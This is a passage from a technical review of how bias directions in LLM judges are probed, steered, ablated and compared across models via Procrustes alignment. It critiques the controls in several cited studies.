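The judge may not use a probe's direction, even a well-tested one. In Jiang's example, a model stores the same fact $y$ in two coordinates, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but the fact remains in the second, where a new probe can read it. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model relies on the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it relies on the second.

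Jiang found this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as counting brackets. After deletion of the probe's direction, a refitted probe went from an accuracy of 1.000 back to 1.000 in one case and from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Deleting direction after direction until no linear probe beat chance gave a very different picture. It cost two pretrained models 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while random deletions of the same size cost under 0.03. The layer where probes worked best was also not the layer where deleting a single direction did the most damage. For a judge, it follows that a bandwagon vector may be one of many vectors that decode the note. Removing it without effect would not show that the judge ignores the note, and a large effect would not show that the judge needs the information. (Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to move the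 score.)

A direction can be mislabeled even when removing it seems to reduce bias. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a stereotype direction from the mean difference between hidden states on stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then removed it from the model. They tested the effect on BBQ, where some questions give too little information and the correct answer is "unknown". In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score on those questions fell in all 11 categories. But that score also falls whenever a model answers "unknown" more often, whatever its preferences. On 1,500 questions that did have an answer, the model switched to "unknown" 20.8% of the time, which was wrong.

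Li and colleagues conclude that the direction was largely about confidence. Its cosine with the direction that shifts the model's preference between the groups was −0.016, about what two random vectors would have. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, the same method did reduce the preference in all six categories tested, with almost no change in the rate of "unknown" answers. The same contrast can thus produce a direction that is accurately labeled a bias direction in one model but not in another, which complicates comparing "the bias direction" between architectures.

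Because Xu and colleagues chose altered answers that had lost points, their judge vectors may simply signal a coming low score. Plain answers with low scores would help test this, since only a readout of the coming score, not one of bandwagon bias, should be high on them. Researchers can also check for contamination by adding it deliberately. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plants an irrelevant topic in the data and measures the cosine between the steering vector and the planted topic's direction. A similar test here would add bad reviews mostly to mathematics answers and check whether the bandwagon vector shifts toward the direction for mathematics.

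### Is a bias a single direction?

All of this assumes that there is a direction to find. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are.

There are good reasons to expect many linear features. Most of a network's operations multiply hidden states by matrices, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this favours features in a form that matrices handle easily. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a single layer can also hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that the next layer can access, as long as few are active at once. Lee and colleagues recount how linear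 probes on a model trained on the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% when researchers had them tell "mine" from "yours" instead. The model encoded the board linearly, but in different terms from those the researchers first tried.

Even this best case offers little support for interpreting a probe's weights as displacements. *How Many Features* gives each feature two vectors, one that represents it in the hidden state and one that a probe uses to recover it. These correspond to the pattern and the filter, respectively.

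The evidence against the strong version is now hard to dismiss. Lee and colleagues list studies from 2025 that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. Another study found linear structure for relations that are common in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work that found several dimensions for refusal and truthfulness, two of the standard examples of single directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, but describes single directions as useful approximations for some features.

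Judging biases may well be among the harder cases. A bandwagon note contains a percentage, and if judges also represent numbers on a curve, the readouts for 10%, 50% and 90% need not fall in order along a line. Xu and colleagues themselves estimate three to five dimensions per bias type. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, while probes usually work best at intermediate layers, a mismatch that has no settled explanation.

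The weak version is too loose to test, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and whether it concerns formation or use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that a claim should state which representations count as the same. This matters when comparing models, because stretching the space of hidden states along one axis changes the cosines between directions but not the accuracy of the best linear classifier, whose weights can adjust. Two models could therefore decode a bias equally well and still have different angles between their bandwagon and authority directions.

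### Tests for the four claims

For a particular judge, layer and cue, each claim would have to pass a test of its own.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Held-out AUC on new questions, next to probes trained on shuffled labels and on a control task matched to the likely shortcut | The real probe does no better than its controls |
| Displacement | Cosine between the classifier vector and the average shift from adding the cue to the same answers, on answers not used for fitting | The cosine is low, or the shifts for individual answers point in many different directions |
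| Use | Change in score after moving the hidden state along the vector, next to random vectors of equal length | Random vectors change the score as much |
| Naming | Readouts on reworded cues, on irrelevant notes of the same form, and on plain answers with low scores | The readout misses the reworded cues or responds to the other texts |

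## Steering experiments: does the direction change the score?

A readout can predict a low score without helping to produce it. Steering tests whether the direction affects the score by adding $\alpha v$ to the judge's hidden state. Xu and colleagues steer one layer at a time with a unit vector $v$, so $\alpha$ is the distance the hidden state moves. The text of the answer stays the same, and the layers above run as usual to produce the score.

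Steering allows two tests. Adding an unfavourable cue's vector to plain answers should lower their scores, as if the cue were there. Subtracting the vector from answers that do have the cue should bring their scores back up. The two tests together are more convincing than either alone, because damaging the judge's hidden state might well lower scores but is less likely to return them to where they were.

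Xu and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of vector. One is the classifier vector. The other two summarise how the cue shifts hidden states. The geometric median is an average of the shifts that outliers barely affect, and the principal-component vector is their main axis. The results differ a lot between the three vectors, so a claim about probe directions has to rest on the results for the classifier vector.

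### Measuring the shift and limiting the push

The main measure is the Wasserstein shift, $W_1$, which is the average distance that one set of scores must move to match another. With equally many scores in both sets, it takes only sorting and subtracting:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_{(i)} - s'_{(i)}|,$$

where $s_{(i)}$ and $s'_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores before and after. Suppose a judge gives four answers 5, 5, 6 and 7, and after steering gives them 4, 5, 5 and 5. The sorted pairs differ by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, so $W_1$ is 1. The mean also falls by 1 here, because no sorted score went up.

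$W_1$ has no sign, so a rise and a fall of the same size give the same value. It also doesn't depend on which answer has which score. If a good answer drops from 8 to 4 and a bad one rises from 4 to 8, $W_1$ is zero.

Since a large enough push will break any model, Xu and colleagues set two limits on $\alpha$. At least 93% of the judge's outputs must still be whole numbers from 1 to 10. The steered scores must also preserve the order of the original scores at least as well as the written cue does, measured by Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). Their search doubles $\alpha$ until it violates a limit, narrows down where that happens, and then tries values just below that point. This takes roughly 100 forward passes per combination of layer, vector and bias. The published shifts are therefore close to the largest that the limits allow, and steering at that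 $\alpha$ need not resemble what a real cue does to the hidden state.

The ranking limit is also looser than it sounds, because the written bandwagon note leaves a rank correlation of only 0.51. A vector that imitates the note may change the order of the answers just as much.

Xu and colleagues report that the shift grows with $\alpha$ in 97% of configurations, so the best $\alpha$ should be right at a limit. But the bandwagon classifier vector has 100% valid outputs and a rank correlation of 0.63, both well within the limits. This may be partly because they chose $\alpha$ on one set of questions and measured the result on another. This vector might have been able to move the scores further.

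### Adding the direction to plain answers

The table gives the results for authority and bandwagon, with the written cues for comparison.

| Cue | Intervention | Layer | Strength | $W_1$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Written "citation needed" markers | – | – | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Authority | Classifier vector | 30 | 62.4 | 1.62 | 0.78 |
| Authority | Principal-component vector | 15 | 8.9 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
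| Authority | Geometric median | 31 | 23.8 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Bandwagon | Written note about reviewers | – | – | 1.66 | 0.51 |
| Bandwagon | Classifier vector | 15 | 5.7 | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| Bandwagon | Principal-component vector | 31 | 75.8 | 3.43 | 0.58 |
| Bandwagon | Geometric median | 7 | 5.0 | 1.33 | 0.71 |

Both classifier vectors change the scores. The authority vector shifts them about twice as far as the written markers do, and the bandwagon vector shifts them about as far as the note does.

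The headline bandwagon figure of 3.43 comes from steering with the principal-component vector. Plain answers average about 5.7 on the test questions, so a drop of that size would put them at about 2.3, near the bottom of the scale. The written note does not cause a drop like that. Xu and colleagues describe steering as reproducing biased scoring, but this result is more like an exaggeration of it.

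They also tried to strengthen the written cues by varying the percentage in the bandwagon note, using more markers and stacking several cues in one answer. The best authority text reached 1.05, well below the classifier vector. The best bandwagon text reached 2.18, above the classifier vector's 1.74, though with a slightly lower rank correlation (0.58 against 0.63). So for bandwagon, the claim that steering beats text holds for the best vector but not for the classifier vector.

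The layer matters for how to read these numbers. Layer 31 is the last one, and after it the judge only converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, each possible token $t$ has a fixed vector $u_t$, and its score before conversion to a probability is $u_t \cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ therefore changes the advantage of the token "3" over the token "6" by

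$$\alpha\,(u_3 - u_6) \cdot v.$$

Any vector for which this is large will lower the judge's scores, even if it has nothing to do with reviewers. The vectors come from answers that had lost points, so the layer 31 hidden states used to compute them already contain the low number the judge is about to print. Steering with such a vector may do little more than set the digit the judge outputs. The authority classifier vector has nearly the same problem, since only one layer comes after it.

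This makes the modest bandwagon result at layer 15 more interesting. The score falls even though half of the judge's layers still process the altered hidden state, and it would be hard to get that effect just by favouring a digit.

The strengths of 5.7 and 62.4 aren't directly comparable. Every layer adds to the hidden state, so its length tends to grow, and a push that is large at layer 15 may be small at layer 30. It would be better to compare each strength with how far the written note itself moves the hidden state along the same vector. A strength of 5.7 is close to the note's own effect if the note moves the state by 5 units, but more than ten times that effect if the note moves it by half a unit.

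### Subtracting it from answers with the cue

For subtraction, Xu and colleagues take only answers that lost at least two points to the cue. They report the share of the gap that steering closes,

$$1 - \frac{W_1(\text{steered},\ \text{plain})}{W_1(\text{cued},\ \text{plain})}.$$

The classifier vector closes 62% of the gap for authority (layer 28, strength 54.7) and 56% for bandwagon (layer 23, strength 12.4). The principal-component vector closes slightly more of the bandwagon gap (61%).

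Xu and colleagues obtained these figures on the same answers they used to estimate the directions, so they repeated the test with cross-validation. They split the answers into five parts, estimated the direction from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. The best vectors closed 54% of the gap for authority and 51% for bandwagon. The best vector is the classifier vector for authority and the principal-component vector for bandwagon, so there is no cross-validated figure to compare with the bandwagon classifier vector's 56%.

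A loss of about a sixth under cross-validation is reassuring. But the selected answers had all lost at least two points, so closing 54% or 51% of the gap still leaves at least 0.92 or 0.98 points, respectively. Xu and colleagues are generous in calling these scores "near-baseline".

Their comparison with a text-based remedy is not very informative. They asked a language model to rewrite each answer in neutral terms, which closed only 11% of the gap for authority and 9% for bandwagon. Deleting the reviewer note would restore the plain answer word for word and close the whole gap. They leave deletion out because a developer would not know in advance which cue an answer contains. That's a fair point about deployment, but the rewrites must have been poor if they left nine tenths of the bandwagon effect.

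Under a stricter requirement that the ranking correlation be at least 0.85, steering closes 42% of the gap for authority bias and 38% for bandwagon bias. Much of the benefit therefore remains even when the order of the answers is mostly preserved.

It is less clear whether subtracting the vector removes a specific bias. If the vector lowers scores in general, subtracting it raises scores in general, including those of cued answers. One could test this by subtracting the same vector at the same strength when the model scores plain answers. Their scores should barely change if the subtraction removes only a specific bias, but would rise above their proper level if it raises scores in general.

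### Random directions and swapped labels

To check whether adding any vector of length 62 would disrupt the judge's scoring, Xu and colleagues replaced each vector with five random ones at the same layer and strength. The random vectors shifted scores by an average of 0.21 in the authority case and 0.31 in the bandwagon case, with largest single shifts of 0.34 and 0.49. The authority classifier vector shifted scores by 1.62, nearly eight times the random average for that case.

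The random control covers only the strongest vector for each bias. The 0.31 for bandwagon is therefore the control for the principal-component vector at layer 31. The classifier vector at layer 15 has no random control, though that is the result where one would be most useful.

Random vectors are also a weak control because they are almost perpendicular to any given direction. A random push of length 62 moves the hidden state by only about one unit along whatever direction the score depends on. The control shows that the judge's scoring doesn't break down under just any disturbance, but not that the authority vector represents missing citations. A stricter control would fit a vector with the same procedure after shuffling the labels, or use the difference between the hidden states of two ordinary answers. These vectors would stay within the directions in which the judge's hidden states vary.

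The other control better tests whether each vector is specific to the bias it is labelled with. Xu and colleagues kept the layer and strength for one bias type but used the vectors of three other types, one at a time. These mismatched vectors moved the scores by an average of 0.71 for authority bias and 1.38 for bandwagon bias, far more than random vectors did but only about two fifths as much as the matching vector.

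Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias types share a small set of directions, and that each type has its own direction within that set. If so, the label "bandwagon" is only partly right, because some of the vector's effect comes from something it shares with the vectors for missing citations, extremist authors and unrevised AI output, perhaps a general signal that something is wrong with the answer. A high readout on the bandwagon vector would then be poor evidence that the judge was reacting to other people's opinions, since a different cue, such as a missing citation, could also produce it.

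The published comparison counts against the idea that all four vectors work through one general "bad answer" axis and differ only in how closely they point along it. If they did, the vector that points along it least should do worse than the average of the other three at any strength, as long as the answers respond alike. None of the four vectors does worse than that average in the comparison.

However, the caption of that comparison describes all the vectors as principal-component vectors at layer 31, while the authority vector's figure of 1.62 matches the classifier vector at layer 30. The principal-component vector for authority reached only 0.84, at its best layer. If the three substitutes were principal-component vectors at layer 31, their 0.71 should be compared with about 0.84 or less, and the authority vector hardly beats vectors with the wrong label. The argument against a single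 axis depends on the authority case because authority has the weakest principal-component vector of the four. The bandwagon row has no such discrepancy.

Subtracting vectors from answers that contain a bias cue would test the vectors' names more cleanly than adding them to plain answers, which contain no cue for a name to match. If the bandwagon vector really represents majorities, subtracting it from answers with "citation needed" markers should change their scores little, while subtracting the authority vector should restore them.

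### Steering against deference to experts

Xu and colleagues derive their authority vector from complaints about missing sources. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) study authority in the more usual sense of expertise, although their models answer multiple-choice questions instead of judging answers. They follow each question with a line of the form "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]", using personas with four levels of expertise in each field.

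A wrong suggestion tends to lower the models' accuracy more when the endorser has a higher rank. When a small DeepSeek reasoning model answers medical exam questions, a wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowers its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a board-certified physician lowers it by 35.6. The model also becomes more confident when the physician is wrong.

For steering, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in the style of each level of expertise. They then computed a mean-difference vector by subtracting the average hidden state for the lowest level from the average for the highest. Because they didn't steer with the probe weights, the results don't directly support claims about those weights. But the design has an advantage. The vector comes from writing style and the test uses job titles, so a vector that merely detected the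 word "physician" would not carry over.

Subtracting the vector moved accuracy under wrong advice from physicians back toward its normal level, and adding it made the models put more trust in low-ranking endorsers. Steering worked best in the middle third of the layers, where much of the model's processing is still to come, unlike at layer 30 or 31 of Llama-3.1-8B.

It's still uncertain whether the vector represents expertise. Professors' answers in the examples are formal and technical, while the others are chatty, so the vector may represent formality. Some examples also contain cues about the writer's status. One low-authority answer begins "In my class, we talked about", which strongly implies that the writer is a student. Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so a push that makes the model less responsive to any hint could produce the same recovery. Testing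 the steered model on correct advice would show whether it also loses the benefit of good advice. If it does, steering has made it less responsive to experts in general, which may not be what a user wants.

### When steering also removes good judgments

Another study showed that worry was justified. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used steering to try to remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Llama-3.1-8B chose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5. Three other models served as reference judges, and their majority vote decided which summary was better. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and dropped cases where the order changed the verdict.

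The steering experiments counted three kinds of vote separately, because a judge that votes for its own summary may be right. They used one vector computed from mean differences and another found by optimisation, which adjusts the vector until the model prefers the desired verdict. Each vector had two versions, one for judges that were told who wrote which summary and one for judges that were not. The table shows how often steering reversed the original vote.

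| Vector | Authorship shown | Wrongly chose itself | Rightly chose itself | Rightly chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Yes | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Mean difference | No | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised | Yes | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised | No | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The mean-difference vectors reverse almost every vote that the judge cast for itself, including the correct votes in the second column, and leave most votes for the other model unchanged. After steering, the judge votes for GPT-3.5 nearly all the time. The vectors seem to mean "choose the other summary", so the 97% in the first column does not show that they specifically correct bias. The optimised vector without authorship is no better, since it reverses about half of the correct votes, both those for the judge and those for the other model, as choosing at random would.

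Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may need several directions or a nonlinear representation. They may be right, but a vector that simply favours one verdict would be enough to explain the mean-difference results. Fine-tuning, the conventional alternative they tested, corrected only 49% of the biased votes, but it reversed only 11% and 8% of the correct ones.

Xu and colleagues limit this kind of damage with their ranking constraint, and a ten-point scale allows partial corrections, which a choice between two summaries does not. Even so, their subtraction test uses only answers on which the cue did harm, the equivalent of the first column.

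### Random directions that also reduce bias

Huang and colleagues give another reason to want more controls on subtraction. They steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B away from four families of cognitive bias, using mean-difference vectors computed from the same contrasting prompts they used for their probes. The bias score, the share of responses that count as biased, fell by 26% to 32%.

The steering vectors were not scaled to length one, so a strength of 1 is the average distance between the two kinds of prompt. For judgment biases and information-processing biases, Qwen needed a strength of 3 at layer 0, which is a very large push at the very start of the model. Its performance on 25 ordinary benchmarks fell by 19.0 percentage points with steering against judgment biases and by 10.8 with steering against information-processing biases. For the other two families, much weaker pushes at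 layer 10 lowered performance by about a point or less. Llama's performance fell by less than a point on average.

The bigger problem is that random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned ones also reduced the bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Vectors from the wrong family of biases worked about as well as those from the right one (average changes in bias score of −0.13 and −0.14, with $p = 0.61$ for the difference). Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the learned directions capture broad structure relevant to bias. But the results with random directions suggest that much of the improvement may come from disturbing the model at all.

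A random push can help here, even though it barely moved the judge's scores in the work of Xu and colleagues, because the measures are different. A biased response follows a particular pattern, such as always taking the first option, and almost any disturbance can break it. Lowering the average score of plain answers requires a push in a consistent direction, which random vectors rarely provide.

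Subtraction is more like the first case. Some of the selected answers will be ones whose scores change easily, and a disturbance that makes the judge rescore them could move many of those scores partway back. Xu and colleagues say their random control covers both tests, but they report figures only for addition. Without random-vector results for subtraction, we can't tell how much of the 54% for authority is due to the direction.

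### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

Xu and colleagues claim that their directions are sufficient to change the score, and the addition results support that. They explicitly don't claim that the judge normally uses these directions when it processes a note about reviewers. Pushing the hidden state along $v$ might lower the score even if a real note lowers it through a different mechanism.

To test necessity, one would remove the direction from the hidden state and see whether the cue still works. This is called ablation. Subtracting a fixed $\alpha v$ does not do it, because every input moves by the same distance and the differences between inputs remain. An ablation instead sets every input to the same readout:

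$$h' = h + (m - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $m$ is the average readout for plain answers. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $m = 0.6$. The hidden state $(1, 1)$ has a readout of 1.4, so the formula moves it by $-0.8$ along $v$, to $(0.52, 0.36)$, which has a readout of 0.6. An input that already has a readout of 0.6 doesn't move at all.

If the bandwagon note still lowered scores by a point and a half after this ablation, the direction would not be necessary for the drop. But a single ablation can miss a great deal if the judge stores the note in several places, as Jiang's models did with facts. Xu and colleagues mention a more thorough method as a natural alternative to their subtraction, but they did not run it. This method erases a concept so that no linear probe can recover it.

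The choice of layer for removing the direction also matters. After removal at layer 15, the hidden state may not stay free of the bias, because later layers can use attention to retrieve the same information from earlier tokens. Removing the direction at the last layer prevents this, but the bias there may be impossible to separate from the low score that the judge is about to give.

The most useful missing experiment is probably a mediation test, which asks how much of the cue's effect passes through the direction. It needs the same answer with and without the note. One runs the judge on the plain answer but replaces its readout with the one from the noted answer:

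$$h' = h_{\text{plain}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{cued}} - v \cdot h_{\text{plain}}\big)\,v.$$

Suppose the plain answer scores 6 and the noted one 4. If the replacement lowers the plain answer's score to 5.5 on average over many such pairs, the direction accounts for about a quarter of the effect at that layer. If the score falls to 4, the direction is enough to account for all of it. The reverse test gives the noted answer its plain readout and measures how much of the lost score returns.

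This would also remove the need to search for a steering strength, because the reviewer note determines how far each hidden state moves. Xu and colleagues name causal tracing and path patching as separate tests of whether the judge normally uses the direction to score answers. Both methods copy hidden states, or parts of them, from one run into another. Path patching can also follow the effect along particular connections, such as the attention steps that bring the reviewer note to the final token. Their pairs of plain and cued answers already provide the material for such a test.

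## Comparing directions between models

Xu and colleagues did all their steering on Llama-3.1-8B. If other judges have the same bandwagon direction, findings from one judge may apply to the rest, and a correction built for one might transfer to another. Two papers compared bias directions across models. Xu and colleagues report cosines between 0.47 and 0.62, while Huang and colleagues report an average of 0.01. The two papers measured different things, because "the same direction" can have several meanings.

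### Four senses of "the same direction"

In the strictest sense, two vectors are the same if they have the same numbers in the same places, but there is no reason to expect this of separately trained models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the standard argument. One can replace a layer's hidden state $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, and build $M^{-1}$ into the layers above. The model then gives the same output for every prompt, but its hidden states at that layer have different coordinates. Training starts from random weights, so which of these equivalent versions it produces is largely a matter of chance.

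Suppose judge B is judge A with every hidden state rotated a quarter turn, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. If A's bandwagon vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then B's is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The two judges give every answer the same score, yet the cosine between their vectors is $-0.48 + 0.48 = 0$. In high dimensions, we should therefore expect a raw cosine of zero whether the two judges share a direction or have unrelated ones. The raw cosine between vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B is undefined because Qwen's vector has more entries.

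A more useful definition of matching is that a single rotation maps all of one judge's bias vectors onto the other's. This is still a strong claim, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. If the bandwagon and authority vectors are 60 degrees apart in one judge, a match requires them to be 60 degrees apart in the other.

The vectors may instead match only after a general linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others. Murphy and Brostow cite theoretical work in which training a model to predict the next token determines its hidden states only up to an invertible linear map, so theory doesn't guarantee a rotation. Stretching also affects the two kinds of vector differently. If $h$ becomes $Mh$, the shift $\delta$ that a note causes becomes $M\delta$, but a classifier vector $w$ must become $M^{-\top}w$ to give the same readouts. Suppose judge C's hidden states are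 judge A's with the second number multiplied by four. A's classifier vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ then corresponds to $(0.6, 0.2)$ in C, which gives identical readouts. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.82, and the usual rotation fit can't improve it because the two judges' hidden states differ by a stretch.

A linear map can carry any single vector onto any other. So if two models' bias directions match after such a map, the match is evidence that the models share something only if the researcher fitted the map on other data.

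In the weakest sense, two directions correspond if they play the same role in their own models. For example, adding each direction to its own judge's activations might lower the scores of plain answers, even though no map fitted on ordinary text takes one direction to the other.

### Finding the rotation

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best lays one model's hidden states over another's. The researcher gives both models the same $n$ texts, subtracts each model's average hidden state, and stacks the results as the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$. The objective, in the form that Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) use in *Fair Fact-Checking*, is

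$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \|AR - B\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Since $R$ doesn't change the length of any row, this expands to

$$\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B),$$

and only the last term depends on $R$. The singular value decomposition writes $A^\top B$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals $\mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)$ with $Z = V^\top R^\top U$. This $Z$ is orthogonal too, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity. That gives

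$$R = UV^\top.$$

(The solution may include a reflection, which also preserves lengths and angles.)

For judges A and B above, take four texts whose hidden states in A are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. In B they are $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Then

$$A^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying A's bandwagon vector by $R$ gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which is B's vector. The cosine rises from 0 to 1, although none of the four texts involved bandwagon bias.

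Rotations align real models imperfectly but surprisingly well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately, each on a single language. Matching a text to its counterpart by nearest hidden state succeeded 0.2% of the time in raw coordinates and 88.7% after one Procrustes rotation. More flexible maps had a lower average error but retrieved fewer correct counterparts, probably because they distorted angles. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a similar result for image networks trained from different random starts, where a rotation aligned the later layers as accurately as a general linear map. It also warns that restricting the map in this way becomes prohibitive when models differ in architecture or dimension, as the three judges do.

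Murphy and Brostow provide more direct evidence for such models, from families that include Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each word, they used the direction at a given layer that most promotes that word in the output. Rotations fitted on some words carried the directions for other words into a second model, where they had 92% of the steering effect achieved with a general linear map. A rotation is therefore a sensible first guess for judges, although a map that works for individual words may still fail for a bias such as distrust of bad reviews.

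### Three judges at layer 25

Xu and colleagues compared classifier vectors from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They first reduced each hidden state to 1,024 numbers so that all three models' hidden states had the same length. For each model $m$, they used a separate random matrix $P_m$ with 1,024 orthonormal rows.

They then took 500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and PubMedQA, chosen so that all three models split the text into the same tokens. They fitted a rotation $R_m$ for each model to the plain answers to these questions by repeated Procrustes alignment, going through the pairs ten times. They mapped each bias vector $v_m$ into the shared space as $R_m P_m v_m$ and rescaled it to length one. Finally, they flipped the signs of vectors where this raised agreement between the models, and computed the cosines.

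| Cue | Llama and Qwen | Llama and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, unfavourable | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Refinement, favourable | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Authority, unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

These cosines correspond to angles between about 52 and 62 degrees. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and here it ranges from 22% to 38%.

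Xu and colleagues call this partial transfer. They propose that the three architectures share a low-dimensional structure for each bias, but that each model represents it in its own rotated coordinates. The alignment is meant to undo such a rotation, so if that were the only difference and the alignment had succeeded, the cosines would be near 1. Either the directions differ by more than a rotation, or the alignment failed to recover the match.

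They also note that refinement ranks first and authority last in all three model pairs, and they infer that the degree of transfer depends on the bias. That may be right, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, because each model's vector appears in two of them. A poorly estimated authority vector in one model would lower two of the three authority values.

### What 500 answers can determine

Five hundred hidden states span at most 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the calibration answers don't constrain the rotation on the other 524 or more. The formula $UV^\top$ still returns a complete rotation, but on those dimensions the result depends on arbitrary details of the software.

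Ahmad and colleagues had the same problem when they aligned different languages within a single model, using 750 claims to fit a rotation in at least 3,072 dimensions. They showed that it did no harm in their case. The unconstrained directions carried at most 1.7% of a new claim's hidden state, and switching to an equally good rotation changed their results by less than 0.001.

A bias vector is a less favourable case than the new claims, which were the same kind of text as the claims used for fitting. Xu and colleagues fitted their rotations on plain answers only, but a bias vector separates plain answers from answers with a note. They also report that the bias-related shift lies off the axes along which hidden states vary most, so the rotation may be poorly determined for much of that shift.

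The effect could be large enough that a perfectly shared direction produces a cosine like those in the table. If a fraction $f$ of each vector's squared length lies in the constrained dimensions, where the two vectors match perfectly, and the arbitrary rotation scrambles the rest, the cosine will be about $f$. For a vector with no special relation to the plain answers, $f$ is about $500/1024 = 0.49$.

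The random projections may lower the cosines further. If the procedure were run on two copies of Llama, each with its own $P$, and hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the average cosine for a randomly chosen vector would be about 0.44 even with unlimited calibration data, because the two projections keep different parts of the space. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which should raise this figure by an amount that would have to be tested. The projection was also avoidable, since Murphy and Brostow apply the singular value decomposition directly to the rectangular matrix that results when two models have hidden states of different lengths.

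Other errors could push the cosines up. A rotation fitted to fewer points than dimensions can fit accidental features of the calibration answers. Xu and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, which produces a classifier vector that is a weighted sum of the hidden states in its training data. MMLU and PubMedQA also supplied training data for the bias vectors. If some of the same plain answers were used for both calibration and training, the rotation was fitted to line up some of the hidden states that make up the vectors.

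Testing the rotations on new texts would catch this kind of overfitting. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) fitted rotations between separate English, Chinese and French models on half of 1,649 sentences and measured agreement on the other half. Murphy and Brostow fitted theirs on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, and also tried rotations fitted to shuffled word pairs. Xu and colleagues don't report a test on new texts or a comparison with shuffled pairs, so it isn't clear how well their rotations align even ordinary answers.

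### What counts as chance?

Xu and colleagues compare their cosines with those of random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, which average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.031$. Every value in the table is more than 14 standard deviations above 0. The vectors are therefore not random, as anyone would have expected.

Trained vectors don't use all 1,024 dimensions equally. If they effectively lay within 50 shared dimensions, cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a cosine of 0.5 would be only three and a half standard deviations from zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found a related problem in general measures of similarity between models. The scores expected by chance depend on the number of dimensions in the hidden states, and picking the best of many layers inflates the scores. After correction,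 most of the reported evidence for global convergence disappeared, although models still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

The more serious omission is that Xu and colleagues don't compare vectors for different biases across models. Llama's bandwagon vector has a cosine of 0.58 with Qwen's bandwagon vector, but they don't report its cosine with Qwen's authority vector. If that is also about 0.5, the models share something broader than bandwagon bias. This is plausible because vectors for the wrong bias also moved Llama's scores in the steering experiments. Three cues and three pairs of models give 18 such mismatched cosines, and the researchers already had every vector needed to compute them.

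The vectors could share a component that detects the bracketed note at the end of all three kinds of altered answer, or one that represents the score the judge is about to give. The favourable refinement note can distinguish these explanations because it raises scores, while the other two cues lower them. The cosine between Llama's refinement vector and Qwen's bandwagon vector should be positive if the shared component detects the note, and negative if it represents the score.

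This test works only if the researchers don't flip the vectors' signs. Sign matching makes sense for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, but a classifier vector always points from plain answers toward answers with the cue, so flipping one hides a disagreement between models. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the procedure flipped any classifier vectors.

### Noise within one model

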